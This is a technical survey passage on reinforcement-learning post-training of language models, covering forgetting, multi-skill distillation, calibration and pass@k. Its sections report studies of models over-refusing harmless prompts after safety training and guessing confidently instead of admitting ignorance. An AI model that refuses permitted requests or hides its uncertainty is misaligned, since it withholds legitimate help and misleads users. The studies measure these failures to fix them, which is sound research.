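The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B, in percent. The first column averages the accuracy on each of the five tasks immediately after training on that task, and the second averages the accuracy on all five after all training is finished. The third averages scores on 11 outside benchmarks, where the starting model averaged 59.5.

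| Method | Just after each task | At the end | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | – |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.3 | 44.7 | 51.8 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO, their own method | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

GSPO, a standard RL method, lost 14 points on the trained tasks and almost nine on the outside benchmarks. Supervised training lost 22 and 15, more than any of the RL methods on both measures. These results show that RL is not immune to forgetting, but they agree with Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues that it forgets less than supervised training.

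The difference in severity has at least two plausible causes. Five tasks in a row give the model more opportunities to drift than one. The tasks were also harder for the starting model, which answered only 21 percent of the navigation questions correctly with the RL prompt. By the calculation above, even the closest solution to such a task is far from the starting model. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, RL began to cause forgetting when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did.

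Luo and colleagues' theoretical objection is that KL on the new task is the wrong quantity to control. They prove a bound that uses the earlier task instead:

change in average reward on the earlier task ≤ B · √(H · D / 2)

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D is the average KL(π_old ‖ π) per token, measured on the earlier task's prompts and on answers from the old policy. If D is zero, the model cannot have forgotten any of the earlier task. For long answers, the guarantee weakens quickly as D grows. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, a D of 0.0001 allows a loss of up to 22 percentage points, and a D of 0.002 allows a complete loss. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large D does not prove that the model has forgotten the task.

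According to the bound, KL on the new task is informative about old tasks only when the prompts are similar enough. This explains why it could predict forgetting in one setting and fail in another. The bound is weaker evidence against RL's Razor than Luo and colleagues suggest. They write that Shenfeld and colleagues credit part of RL's advantage to the KL penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments had no penalty. In the table above, the penalty raised GRPO's final accuracy by almost four points, though Luo and colleagues found no consistent gain across their three model sizes.

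CPO is designed to limit drift on earlier tasks without storing their data. After each task, it records which weights moved most, and in later tasks it penalizes changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights left the final average at 56.2 percent, almost the same as GSPO's. Forgetting therefore seems to depend heavily on which weights change, even though the total change in the weights is a poor predictor of it. CPO also kept the policy closer to its earlier behaviour on the old tasks, which is desirable according to the bound. Its average on the outside benchmarks was high, but its score on RealWorldQA, which tests understanding of everyday scenes, fell from 68.2 to 49.4 percent.

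## Training many skills without losing earlier ones

People expect one assistant to solve math problems, fix software, use tools, follow detailed instructions and hold a conversation. RL on one skill doesn't reliably improve the others and can damage them, as Luo and colleagues found when they trained a model on five tasks in a row. Using a separate model for each skill would avoid the damage, but running them all would be expensive, and a system would have to pick the right model for each question.

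The skills are awkward to train together because their training differs so much. A program can check a mathematics answer instantly, but checking a software repair requires running the project's tests, and judging conversation usually requires a reward model. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measured average answers of about 10,500 tokens in mathematics and code but only 409 in instruction following. A domain that is much too easy or too hard also adds little to a GRPO update, because few of its prompts get both right and wrong answers.

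The rewards can also conflict. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report this in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, which describes training an open NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters. Training the model to obey checkable instructions, such as a 200-word limit, could lower its chat quality, and training it on human preferences could make it worse at following instructions. Some RL with checkable rewards shortened its reasoning, which could make it worse at mathematics.

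### All domains in one run

The simplest design trains one model on prompts from every domain together. Each batch contains a fixed share of prompts from each domain, and each domain has its own scorer. GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so the scorers don't need a common scale. The run produces a single model that practises every skill throughout training.

The weakness of this design is that very different tasks share one learning rate, schedule and stopping point. Fast tasks also wait for slow ones. In NVIDIA's programming stage, checking a batch of 2,048 programs took about seven minutes on 384 processor cores, and a mixed batch would delay every instruction-following answer by that long. If one domain's reward is faulty, the developers have to restart the run for every domain.

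Yang and colleagues therefore mixed only compatible domains. One stage combined science questions, tool use and structured output, which have similar answer lengths and checking times, and they saw no benchmark losses. When they added other domains to training on long documents, scores on unrelated benchmarks fell.

### One domain after another

In sequential training, each stage continues training the model from the previous stage. Developers can choose the reward, answer length and learning rate separately for each domain. But later stages do not reward the earlier skills, so those skills can decay, and the outcome depends on the order of the stages.

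After supervised fine-tuning, NVIDIA trained its model in this order:

1. instruction following, for about 180 steps
2. science questions, tool use and structured output, for about 70 steps
3. distillation from earlier versions of the model, for 40 to 50 steps
4. human preferences, for about 30 steps
5. long documents, for about 30 steps
6. competitive programming
7. software repair

Yang and colleagues trained the model on instruction following first because later training on human preferences restored the chat quality this had damaged and hardly affected instruction following. They say the best order depends on the model, and they used a different order for this model's predecessor. A developer may therefore have to find a new order whenever the starting model or the tasks change.

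They describe RL stages as remarkably resistant to forgetting, which agrees with the evidence on on-policy data. But performance still fluctuated noticeably across benchmarks as they added more tasks, even with a carefully chosen order. They used the third stage to correct this.

### Distillation on the student's own answers

On-policy distillation combines the sampling of RL with a score for every token. The student writes an answer y to a prompt x, and a frozen teacher model calculates how probable it would have found each token. Training minimizes

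L(π) = E[(1/|y|) · Σ_t KL(π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_T(· | x, y_<t))]

where π is the student, π_T the teacher and |y| the number of tokens in the answer. Programs can estimate the gradient from the sampled tokens alone by giving each one the advantage

A_t = log π_T(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Suppose the student has written "12 × 12 =" and has three candidates for the next token.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage if sampled |
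|---|---|---|---|
| 124 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 |
| 144 | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.98 |
| 142 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the student samples 124, the update makes that token less likely, whereas if it samples 144, the update makes it more likely. The KL divergence at this position is 0.6 · 1.79 − 0.3 · 0.98, or about 0.78 nats.

This is the drift penalty from RLHF with the reward removed and the teacher in place of the reference model. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from a company that offers a model-training service, notes that a program that already has a KL penalty needs only a one-line change. The post also gives an example of how token scores locate a mistake. A small model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began each mistaken line of reasoning received the largest penalties, while the wrong final answer received almost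 none because it followed from the reasoning before it. RL with a single reward would have to find where the reasoning went wrong by comparing many answers.

The method extends easily to several specialists. Developers copy one supervised model several times, train each copy with RL on its own domain, and then distill all the copies into one student that starts from the same supervised model. During distillation, the specialist for each prompt's domain acts as the teacher. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Separate teams can train the specialists in parallel, and a failed run affects only one domain. The main drawbacks are that merging can't start until every specialist is trained, and that the student mostly learns what its teachers can already do.

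### Recovering a damaged skill

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew the company's internal documents, and started with Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well. The model became worse at following instructions because of training on text, not RL. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following |
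|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70 percent documents, 30 percent chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41 | 83 |

The chat data paired public prompts with Qwen3-8B's own answers, so it was a form of self-generated replay. Replay prevented most of the damage, and distillation then recovered four of the six points that were still missing. Knowledge of the documents also rose from 36 to 41 percent, although the distillation prompts were unrelated to them. Perhaps the model had become better at answering questions about what it already knew. This is a company's account of one model, so it shows that recovery is possible but not how reliable it is.

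NVIDIA used three teachers for its recovery stage. The mathematics teacher was the supervised model from before any RL, so learning from it restored mathematical ability that the earlier stages had weakened. The teacher for human preferences came from a separate RLHF run, and the third was a checkpoint from the first two stages.

Yang and colleagues compared distillation with RL by the number of training steps each needed. With only mathematics prompts, RL with GRPO raised the score on the AIME 2025 competition from 89.9 to 91.0 percent in 25 steps, while distillation reached 92.0 percent within 30. The difference was larger for chat quality on ArenaHard.

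| Method | Steps | Difficult prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF (also with GRPO) | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF (also with GRPO) | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Comparing training steps understates how much less sampling distillation needed than RLHF. NVIDIA's usual settings were 512 answers per step for distillation and 2,048 for RLHF. If the comparison used them, distillation needed about 27,000 answers and RLHF about 328,000. These figures leave out the training of the teacher, which had itself learned from RLHF. In a Qwen team result that Thinking Machines cites, a small model reached 74.4 percent on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU-hours of distillation, compared with 67.6 percent after 17,920 GPU-hours of RL, but the distillation figure again excludes training the larger teacher. Transferring or restoring a skill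 through distillation takes little compute once some model has the skill, but the total compute still includes the RL that produced it.

### Two comparisons that disagree

NVIDIA's report describes one successful recipe without testing it against alternatives. Two other groups ran controlled comparisons, starting every method from the same supervised model. Ma and colleagues, mostly at Xiaomi and Peking University, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, instruction following and software repair. Gao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, trained the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 on mathematics, programming and instruction following.

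The table shows the percentage of the specialists' improvement that each combined model achieved. A score of 0 matches the supervised model and 100 matches the specialists. The two groups averaged over domains slightly differently.

| Method | Ma and colleagues, 30B | Gao and colleagues, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed RL | 88 | 49 |
| Sequential RL | 78 | – |
| Supervised training on the specialists' answers | 82 | – |
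| Average of the specialists' weights | 33 | 33 |
| Sum of the specialists' weight changes | 86 | 72 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 94 | 36 |
| The same, with Gao and colleagues' corrections | – | 83 |

In Ma and colleagues' experiment, sequential training kept 98 percent of the gain in instruction following, trained first, but only 57 percent of the gain in mathematics, trained second. Mathematics scores fell while the model learned software repair. This is evidence against training skills in a plain sequence, but not against NVIDIA's whole method, which also includes a recovery stage and orders the skills to limit interference.

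Distillation's lead over mixed RL is less secure. Nearly two-thirds of it comes from software repair, where the distilled model scored 50.4 percent and the mixed one 48.8. Each model attempted the test's 500 problems once, so the difference is eight problems. Ma and colleagues also developed the method they were testing. They report that distillation came close to the specialists' scores in instruction following and software repair after 25,000 to 30,000 answers per domain, while mixed RL needed 150,000 or more. But distillation's count excludes the specialists' own training, which took at least 150,000 answers each.

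Combining the weights directly did surprisingly well. A plain average of three specialists keeps a third of the change that each one made to the starting weights, and in both studies it achieved almost exactly a third of their gain. Task arithmetic instead adds the changes together:

θ = θ_0 + λ · Σ_d (θ_d − θ_0)

Here θ_0 is the starting model, θ_d is the specialist for domain d, and λ is a scaling factor. This method beat mixed RL in Gao and colleagues' study and nearly matched it in the other study, without further training. Ma and colleagues consider it unreliable because the result depends on λ and varies between skills. It achieved all of the gain in instruction following but only 73 percent of the gain in mathematics.

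### Why short answers received so little training

Gao and colleagues first suspected that their three specialist teachers were giving the student conflicting training signals. For every token the student generated, they measured the difference between the highest and lowest log probabilities the teachers assigned. The difference averaged only 0.126 nats and exceeded 1 nat for fewer than 1% of tokens. When they removed the tokens with the largest differences from training, the student's scores fell.

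The main problem was how the training signal was divided. Their loss gave every token equal weight, so a domain's share of the update was

share of d = n_d · L_d / Σ_j n_j · L_j

where n_d is the number of prompts from domain d and L_d the average answer length. Instruction following supplied 20.3 percent of the prompts but only 0.99 percent of the tokens. To give it a third of the tokens by adding prompts, they would have needed about 34 times as many.

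*DAPO* weighted all tokens equally to correct GRPO's length bias within a single domain. In training across several domains, the same weighting gave the domain with short answers almost no influence. Ma and colleagues divided each answer's loss by its length, so short and long answers counted equally. This may help explain why plain distillation worked so much better for them, though the models and tasks also differed.

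Gao and colleagues corrected the imbalance in three ways:

- They weighted the domains so that each supplied a third of the effective tokens. This raised the instruction-following score from 43.6 to 47.5.
- They adjusted those weights during training to favor domains where the student was still far from its teacher. An equal split alone doesn't stay balanced, because the student catches up with some teachers sooner than with others. The opposite rule, which favored domains with small gaps, made training collapse at step 74.
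- They recalculated the student's probabilities before each of the four updates from a batch, since the advantages were otherwise out of date after the first.

Together these changes raised the share of the specialists' gain that distillation achieved from 36 to 83 percent, but the corrections account for only part of that increase. The final version also used larger batches with several updates each, and plain distillation achieved 54 percent under the same conditions. That is slightly more than mixed RL achieved, so the ranking of the two uncorrected methods depends on such settings.

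### A stronger teacher can be worse

Specialists trained from the student's own starting model seem to be much safer teachers than an outside model. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model. The student scored 54.5 percent on AIME 2026 before distillation and 65.3 percent after distillation from the original specialist. With the outside teacher, its score fell to 51.6 percent, or to 0.4 percent when the loss compared the teacher's 64 most likely tokens instead of only the sampled one.

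The outside teacher started much further from the student, at about 0.19 nats per token compared with 0.04. The student's reasoning was often improbable under the teacher, so most of the feedback was negative, and the student's answers became less varied. A large distance doesn't always prevent learning, since the Qwen team successfully distilled its small models from larger ones, but a developer can't choose a teacher by its benchmark score alone.

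### When the specialists are no longer available

Developers often add skills over months and may no longer have the earlier specialist models when they add a new skill. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) tested what to keep in that case. He distilled five public specialists into the 1.5-billion-parameter student they had been trained from, in the order logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following.

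In the replay version, some steps of each stage use prompts from earlier domains, with the student from the end of the previous stage as the teacher. This limits drift on the earlier tasks' prompts, which is the drift that matters in Luo and colleagues' bound, and it requires keeping only one old model. The alternative is to add a recovery stage at the end, with saved copies of the student from every stage as teachers.

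The table gives the average score over 14 tests, on which the original student averaged 35.7. The last column gives equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

| Method | Training steps | Average | With balanced safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist after another | 104 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
| With 7 replay steps per stage, shared by all earlier domains | 132 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
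| With 7 replay steps per stage for each earlier domain | 174 | 49.0 | 47.5 |
| One after another, then recovery | 139 | 48.6 | 46.9 |
| All specialists at once | 208 | 49.0 | 47.6 |
| Merging the specialists' weights | 0 | 52.3 | 54.0 |

Without replay, the worst losses came during safety training, when the average score on the logic, mathematics and code tests fell from 49.1 to 39.5. Some of this drop may reflect a change in answer format, because one of the logic tests counts only answers inside a box. With enough replay, the student matched one that had learned from all five specialists at once. But the number of replay steps grows quickly as domains are added. At seven replay steps per earlier domain, a sequence of five domains needs 70 replay steps, while twenty domains would need 1,330, about three-quarters of all training.

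Replay also preserved the safety specialist's tendency to refuse harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. The specialist answered only 25 percent of these prompts, compared with 89 percent for the original student. The students that kept their safety training best answered between 16 and 27 percent. In the ordinary average, their extra refusals of harmful requests outweighed this loss, but the version with less replay had a higher balanced score than they did.

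The best result in this study came from merging the specialists' weights with TIES, a method that keeps only the largest changes from each specialist and resolves conflicts in their direction. Conditions for merging were unusually favorable because each specialist's weights differed from the student's by at most half a percent in overall size. TIES can also merge specialists as they become available, without keeping the earlier ones. That version averaged 50.4, but it responded safely to only 20 percent of one set of harmful prompts. Qiu worked independently of the large developers and measured how much scores varied across repeated evaluations, but trained most versions only once and on a very small model.

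### What large developers do

Several large developers have moved toward distillation from specialists:

- DeepSeek trained specialists for DeepSeek-V3.2 and then fine-tuned one model on their answers, according to Ma and colleagues. For its successor, DeepSeek-V4, it distilled more than ten teachers, according to Gao and colleagues.
- Moonshot AI used nine teachers for Kimi K3, divided by domain and by how long the model should reason, as Gao and colleagues also describe.
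- NVIDIA used more than ten specialists for Nemotron 3 Ultra, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). Qiu adds that an earlier version of the student served as the teacher wherever there was no specialist.
- Z.ai trained GLM-5 in sequence and ended with a distillation stage taught by the final model of each earlier stage, according to Qiu.
- Xiaomi used specialists in mathematics, programming, instruction following, software repair and tool use for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters.

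Ma and colleagues report that Xiaomi's model matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks, but fell short by 2.2 points on instruction following and 0.8 on software repair. These are the developer's own figures, with no mixed or sequential run for comparison. Qiu notes that the reports on the models with a joint distillation stage and on GLM-5 also don't compare the two approaches at the same training budget. The popularity of distillation is therefore weak evidence that it produces the best model. Large companies may also favor it because separate teams can work on different skills without waiting for one another.

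## What still gets worse

A model can keep its benchmark average through RL and still become worse to use. GPT-4 was an early example. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it averaged 73.7 percent on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF and 74.0 percent after, whereas InstructGPT had lost points on public benchmarks a year earlier. But two graphs in the report show that post-training made GPT-4's confidence a much poorer guide to whether its answers were right.

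### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. OpenAI took the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D on part of MMLU, grouped them by size, and checked how often the options in each group were correct. The pretrained model's probabilities generally matched how often the options were correct, but the match was much worse after post-training.

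A reward for correct answers can cause this by itself. Suppose that a group of questions look alike to the model, and that A is the right answer to 70 percent of them and B to the rest. If the model gives A a probability of p, the pretraining loss is

−0.7 · log p − 0.3 · log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.7, so pretraining favors a calibrated model. The average reward under RL is

0.7 · p + 0.3 · (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4 · p

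which is highest at p = 1. The best policy always answers A with complete confidence and is wrong 30 percent of the time. A KL penalty against the calibrated model softens this, but only if it is strong. By the formula for π*, p is 0.78 at β = 1 and already 0.99 at β = 0.1.

RL may still not be the main cause of poor calibration in practice. OpenAI compared only the pretrained and finished models, while *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured the training stages separately. It found that supervised training on instructions harmed calibration significantly, and more so the longer it lasted, while the RLHF that followed did little further harm.

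It is unclear how much this problem persists in newer models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training still degrades calibration because developers seldom measure it, but the evidence it cites for the general claim is again OpenAI's. It also cites a 2026 finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as a user's.

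Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, one with supervised fine-tuning, one with GRPO and one with on-policy distillation. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were. The table's second column shows how well the model's confidence before any reasoning separated the problems it went on to solve from those it did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The last two columns give accuracy, in percent, when the model samples many solutions and the most common answer is used, counting either all the solutions or only the most confident tenth.

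| Model | Ranking before reasoning | Vote among all | Vote among most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Supervised | 0.53 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| RL | 0.32 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

Before reasoning, the RL model tended to be more confident on the problems it would fail. Reversing its ranking would give 0.68, better than any of the others, so its confidence still carried information about which problems it would fail. Some of this may be noise, because one of the four tests has 40 problems and the RL model failed only about five of them. After reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of all. But confidence can rank answers well and still be far too high throughout, so these results don't show whether RL harms calibration in the strict sense.

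Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model again with calibration as part of the goal. This gave a lower calibration error than the preference-trained model had.
- *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses the model's own token-level confidence as the reward, and reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.
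- *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pretrained model to correct the post-trained model's confidence without changing any weights. It warns that users may then put more trust in answers that can still be wrong.

### Questions that have no answer

Most pass-or-fail rewards give "I don't know" the same 0 as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how this affects a model's tendency to decline questions it can't answer. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then tested them on problems that lack essential information. In one problem, the model must find the number erased from a list of consecutive integers, given the average of the rest, but isn't told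 where the list starts. An RL-trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and gave a definite answer.

Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 30 percent of a set of unanswerable word problems before RL and on 8 percent after it. On all three sets of unanswerable questions, the other models also refused less often after RL.

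As a fix, Shi and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. The table compares ordinary RL with this version, in percent.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, AMC 2023 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 55 → 47 |
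| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 57 → 47 |

The smallest model hardly learned to refuse unanswerable mathematics problems until they made up 30 percent of its training. For the other three models, the repair clearly worked on mathematics. Accuracy losses on other tests were mostly smaller, at 0 to 5 points.

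Some loss of accuracy follows from the reward. If a model can't tell whether a problem is answerable, refusing yields an average reward of 0.1, because one problem in ten is unanswerable. Guessing yields 0.9 times the chance of solving an answerable problem, so refusing yields more reward when that chance is below about 11 percent. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest model lost 10 points on AMC while still answering nearly everything.

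The result on factual questions is less convincing than Shi and colleagues suggest. They take it as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical. A model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would also score close to 100 percent, and users would find it useless.

Newer small models still have trouble with unsolvable problems. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) trained Qwen3 models with RL on a mixture that included unsolvable puzzles. The 1.7-billion-parameter model recognized 36.0 percent of unsolvable logic puzzles before this training and 47.3 percent after it. Its overall average across tasks rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 percent.

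### Instructions during long reasoning

A user may ask for a solution in French, or in under 200 words, but a reward based only on the final number doesn't depend on whether the model complies. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built a benchmark, MathIF, to test whether models follow such instructions while solving mathematics problems. They found that models often followed instructions less well after RL for reasoning, and also after training to imitate long solutions from another model. The decline was greater when the model wrote longer answers. Simple interventions restored some of the lost ability but lowered reasoning performance.

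*ReasonIF* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions about the reasoning itself, such as what language, format or length to use. It tested newer open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3, along with DeepSeek-R1. Even the best model followed the instructions in fewer than 25 percent of its reasoning traces, and compliance fell further on harder problems. The researchers explored two fixes, asking the model to reason over several turns and fine-tuning it on synthetic examples.

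This is a weakness of reasoning models, but they may have had it before RL. A low score after RL doesn't show that the same model would have done better before it. Ordinary instruction following also seems easier to restore, at least when developers train for it. DeepSeek's extra training stages made R1 much better at following instructions than R1-Zero.

### Measuring more than accuracy

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tests for losses across a much wider range of behaviour, using 52 measures from 28 existing benchmarks. Some cover what a model can do under good conditions, including knowledge, reasoning and performance in other languages. Others cover its default habits, such as when it refuses, how completely it answers and how much it writes. The rest cover how reliably it carries out a request, such as whether it keeps to an output format, uses tools, cites sources and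 stays consistent over several turns.

They trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. They mostly used supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than RL. DPO trains a model on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, without sampling new ones. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model's multilingual performance fell by 16.4 percent, even though its scores on two popular tests rose slightly, by 0.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by 0.7 percent on IFEval.

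Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage. In one comparison under matched conditions, it lowered the average over all measures by 12.7 percent, while DPO lowered it by less than 3 percent. Running DPO after supervised fine-tuning could also repair some of the damage. In the Llama models, supervised fine-tuning lowered instruction following by 13.5 percent, and DPO then reduced that loss to 1.7 percent. The only part of Thede and colleagues' study that bears directly on RL is their test of GRPO, which they ran only on medium-sized models with legal data. The average loss was similar to DPO's, but some models got noticeably worse at following instructions.

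Some of the changes that Thede and colleagues count are not clearly losses. Supervised training made the Gemma models' answers 39 percent less verbose, which many users might welcome. It also made the models 55 percent less willing to attempt tasks with missing information. Thede and colleagues treat this lower willingness as forgetting, whereas Shi and colleagues trained their models to refuse questions that can't be answered. The two studies used different prompts, but a developer would still have to decide which behaviour is right before calling a change in either direction a repair.

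Changing the training data did not reliably prevent losses. Thede and colleagues replaced the legal mixture with the same amount of general data from Tülu 3 and changed nothing else. The models then handled rephrased questions better and kept to output formats more reliably, but they lost slightly more in mathematics and reasoning, followed instructions slightly less well and refused fewer unsafe requests. Removing the general data from the legal mixture also had mixed effects.

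Thede and colleagues conclude that the losses depend on finer details of the data than its subject. This fits Liang and colleagues' argument that a model learns the style of its example answers along with their meaning. General data only replaces one style with another. Marek and colleagues prevented most forgetting by replaying text the model had generated itself. The result doesn't contradict theirs, because neither mixture replayed the models' own earlier answers.

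Two methods that keep the model closer to its starting point gave more predictable results. Merging the old and new weights reduced the losses, as did LoRA with a small set of added weights, but both methods also reduced the improvement on legal tasks.

Even a complete set of tests at the end of training can miss a weakness that only later training exposes. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95 percent of held-out problems. After one pass of ordinary instruction tuning, the first copy's score fell to 86.0 percent, while the second's stayed at 94.8. Under harsher later training, the first copy's score fell as low as 22.5 percent.

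A third copy that saw the same few problems with a new solution each time was unharmed, so the repeated text caused the damage. Five updates of further reasoning training restored almost everything the damaged copy had lost. The damage came from supervised training, and RL probably avoids this problem because it normally samples new solutions at every step. But the result matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model that someone else has trained.

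### When the untrained model solves more problems

RL can also reduce the variety of solutions a model finds. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the expected pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a pretrained model solves problem A 30 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time. After RL, it solves A 90 percent of the time and never solves B. The table gives the average over the two problems, in percent.

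| | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 16 | 55 | 99.7 |
| After RL | 45 | 50 | 50 |

The RL model is far better on a single attempt, but the pretrained model overtakes it once each has seven attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with versions trained by RL with checkable rewards. On mathematics, programming and questions about images, the RL versions scored higher at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them at larger k, usually in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than its RL version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256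 steadily fell.

A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. The pretrained model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. The RL model had also solved 25, with at least one valid line of reasoning for 23. The same pattern also appeared in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass a full set of tests.

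They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. The pretrained model could solve almost all the AIME 2024 problems that the RL model solved. It also gave the RL model's solutions a relatively high probability, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

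Entropy collapse explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues sampled from the RL model at a higher temperature, so that its entropy matched the pretrained model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the pretrained model's. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, even though the penalty is meant to preserve the starting model's behaviour.

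How much the lost solutions matter depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks a question once is better off with the RL version. The loss matters more when a program can check hundreds of attempts and keep one that works, or when developers want to train the model further with RL. All the models in this study date from 2024 or early 2025, so the study doesn't show whether the pattern holds after the much longer RL runs developers have used since.

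### A task that RL did teach

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim that RL can't add anything new. They cite ProRL's gains on puzzles its starting model did poorly on, but argue that large mixed training sets make it hard to tell what a model has learned. For a cleaner test, they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape the robots carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining.

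In one family of puzzles, a factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a certain sequence of colors. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each. After RL on 742 training puzzles, it solved all 100.

Ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward had failed because every attempt earned 0. Sun and colleagues therefore started with partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, but by then a few programs, though only a few, passed every test, so the team switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent.

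Training first on puzzles about matching patterns also prepared the model for this family, but training first on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit never led to a complete solution.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Yue and colleagues tested RL with rewards for complete success, which can't reinforce a solution that never appears, while Sun and colleagues rewarded smaller steps toward the solution. If all 12,800 of the starting model's attempts to write a correct program failed, its average success rate was very likely below 0.03 percent, but not necessarily zero. The skill gained through RL is still new for practical purposes, since nobody could have obtained it by sampling a few hundred answers from the starting model. That model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't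 measure what RL can add to a purely pretrained model.

What the model learns this way transfers unevenly. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same starting model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could then combine features it had practised separately, such as a moving box and gravity, and for some combinations it solved 60 to 70 percent of problems, up from almost none. It still failed nearly every problem that needed a different kind of solution, such as one in which the ball repeats the same path forever. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims that training on a planned sequence of tasks produces gains beyond the starting model.

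## Whether the breakthrough was the idea or the engineering

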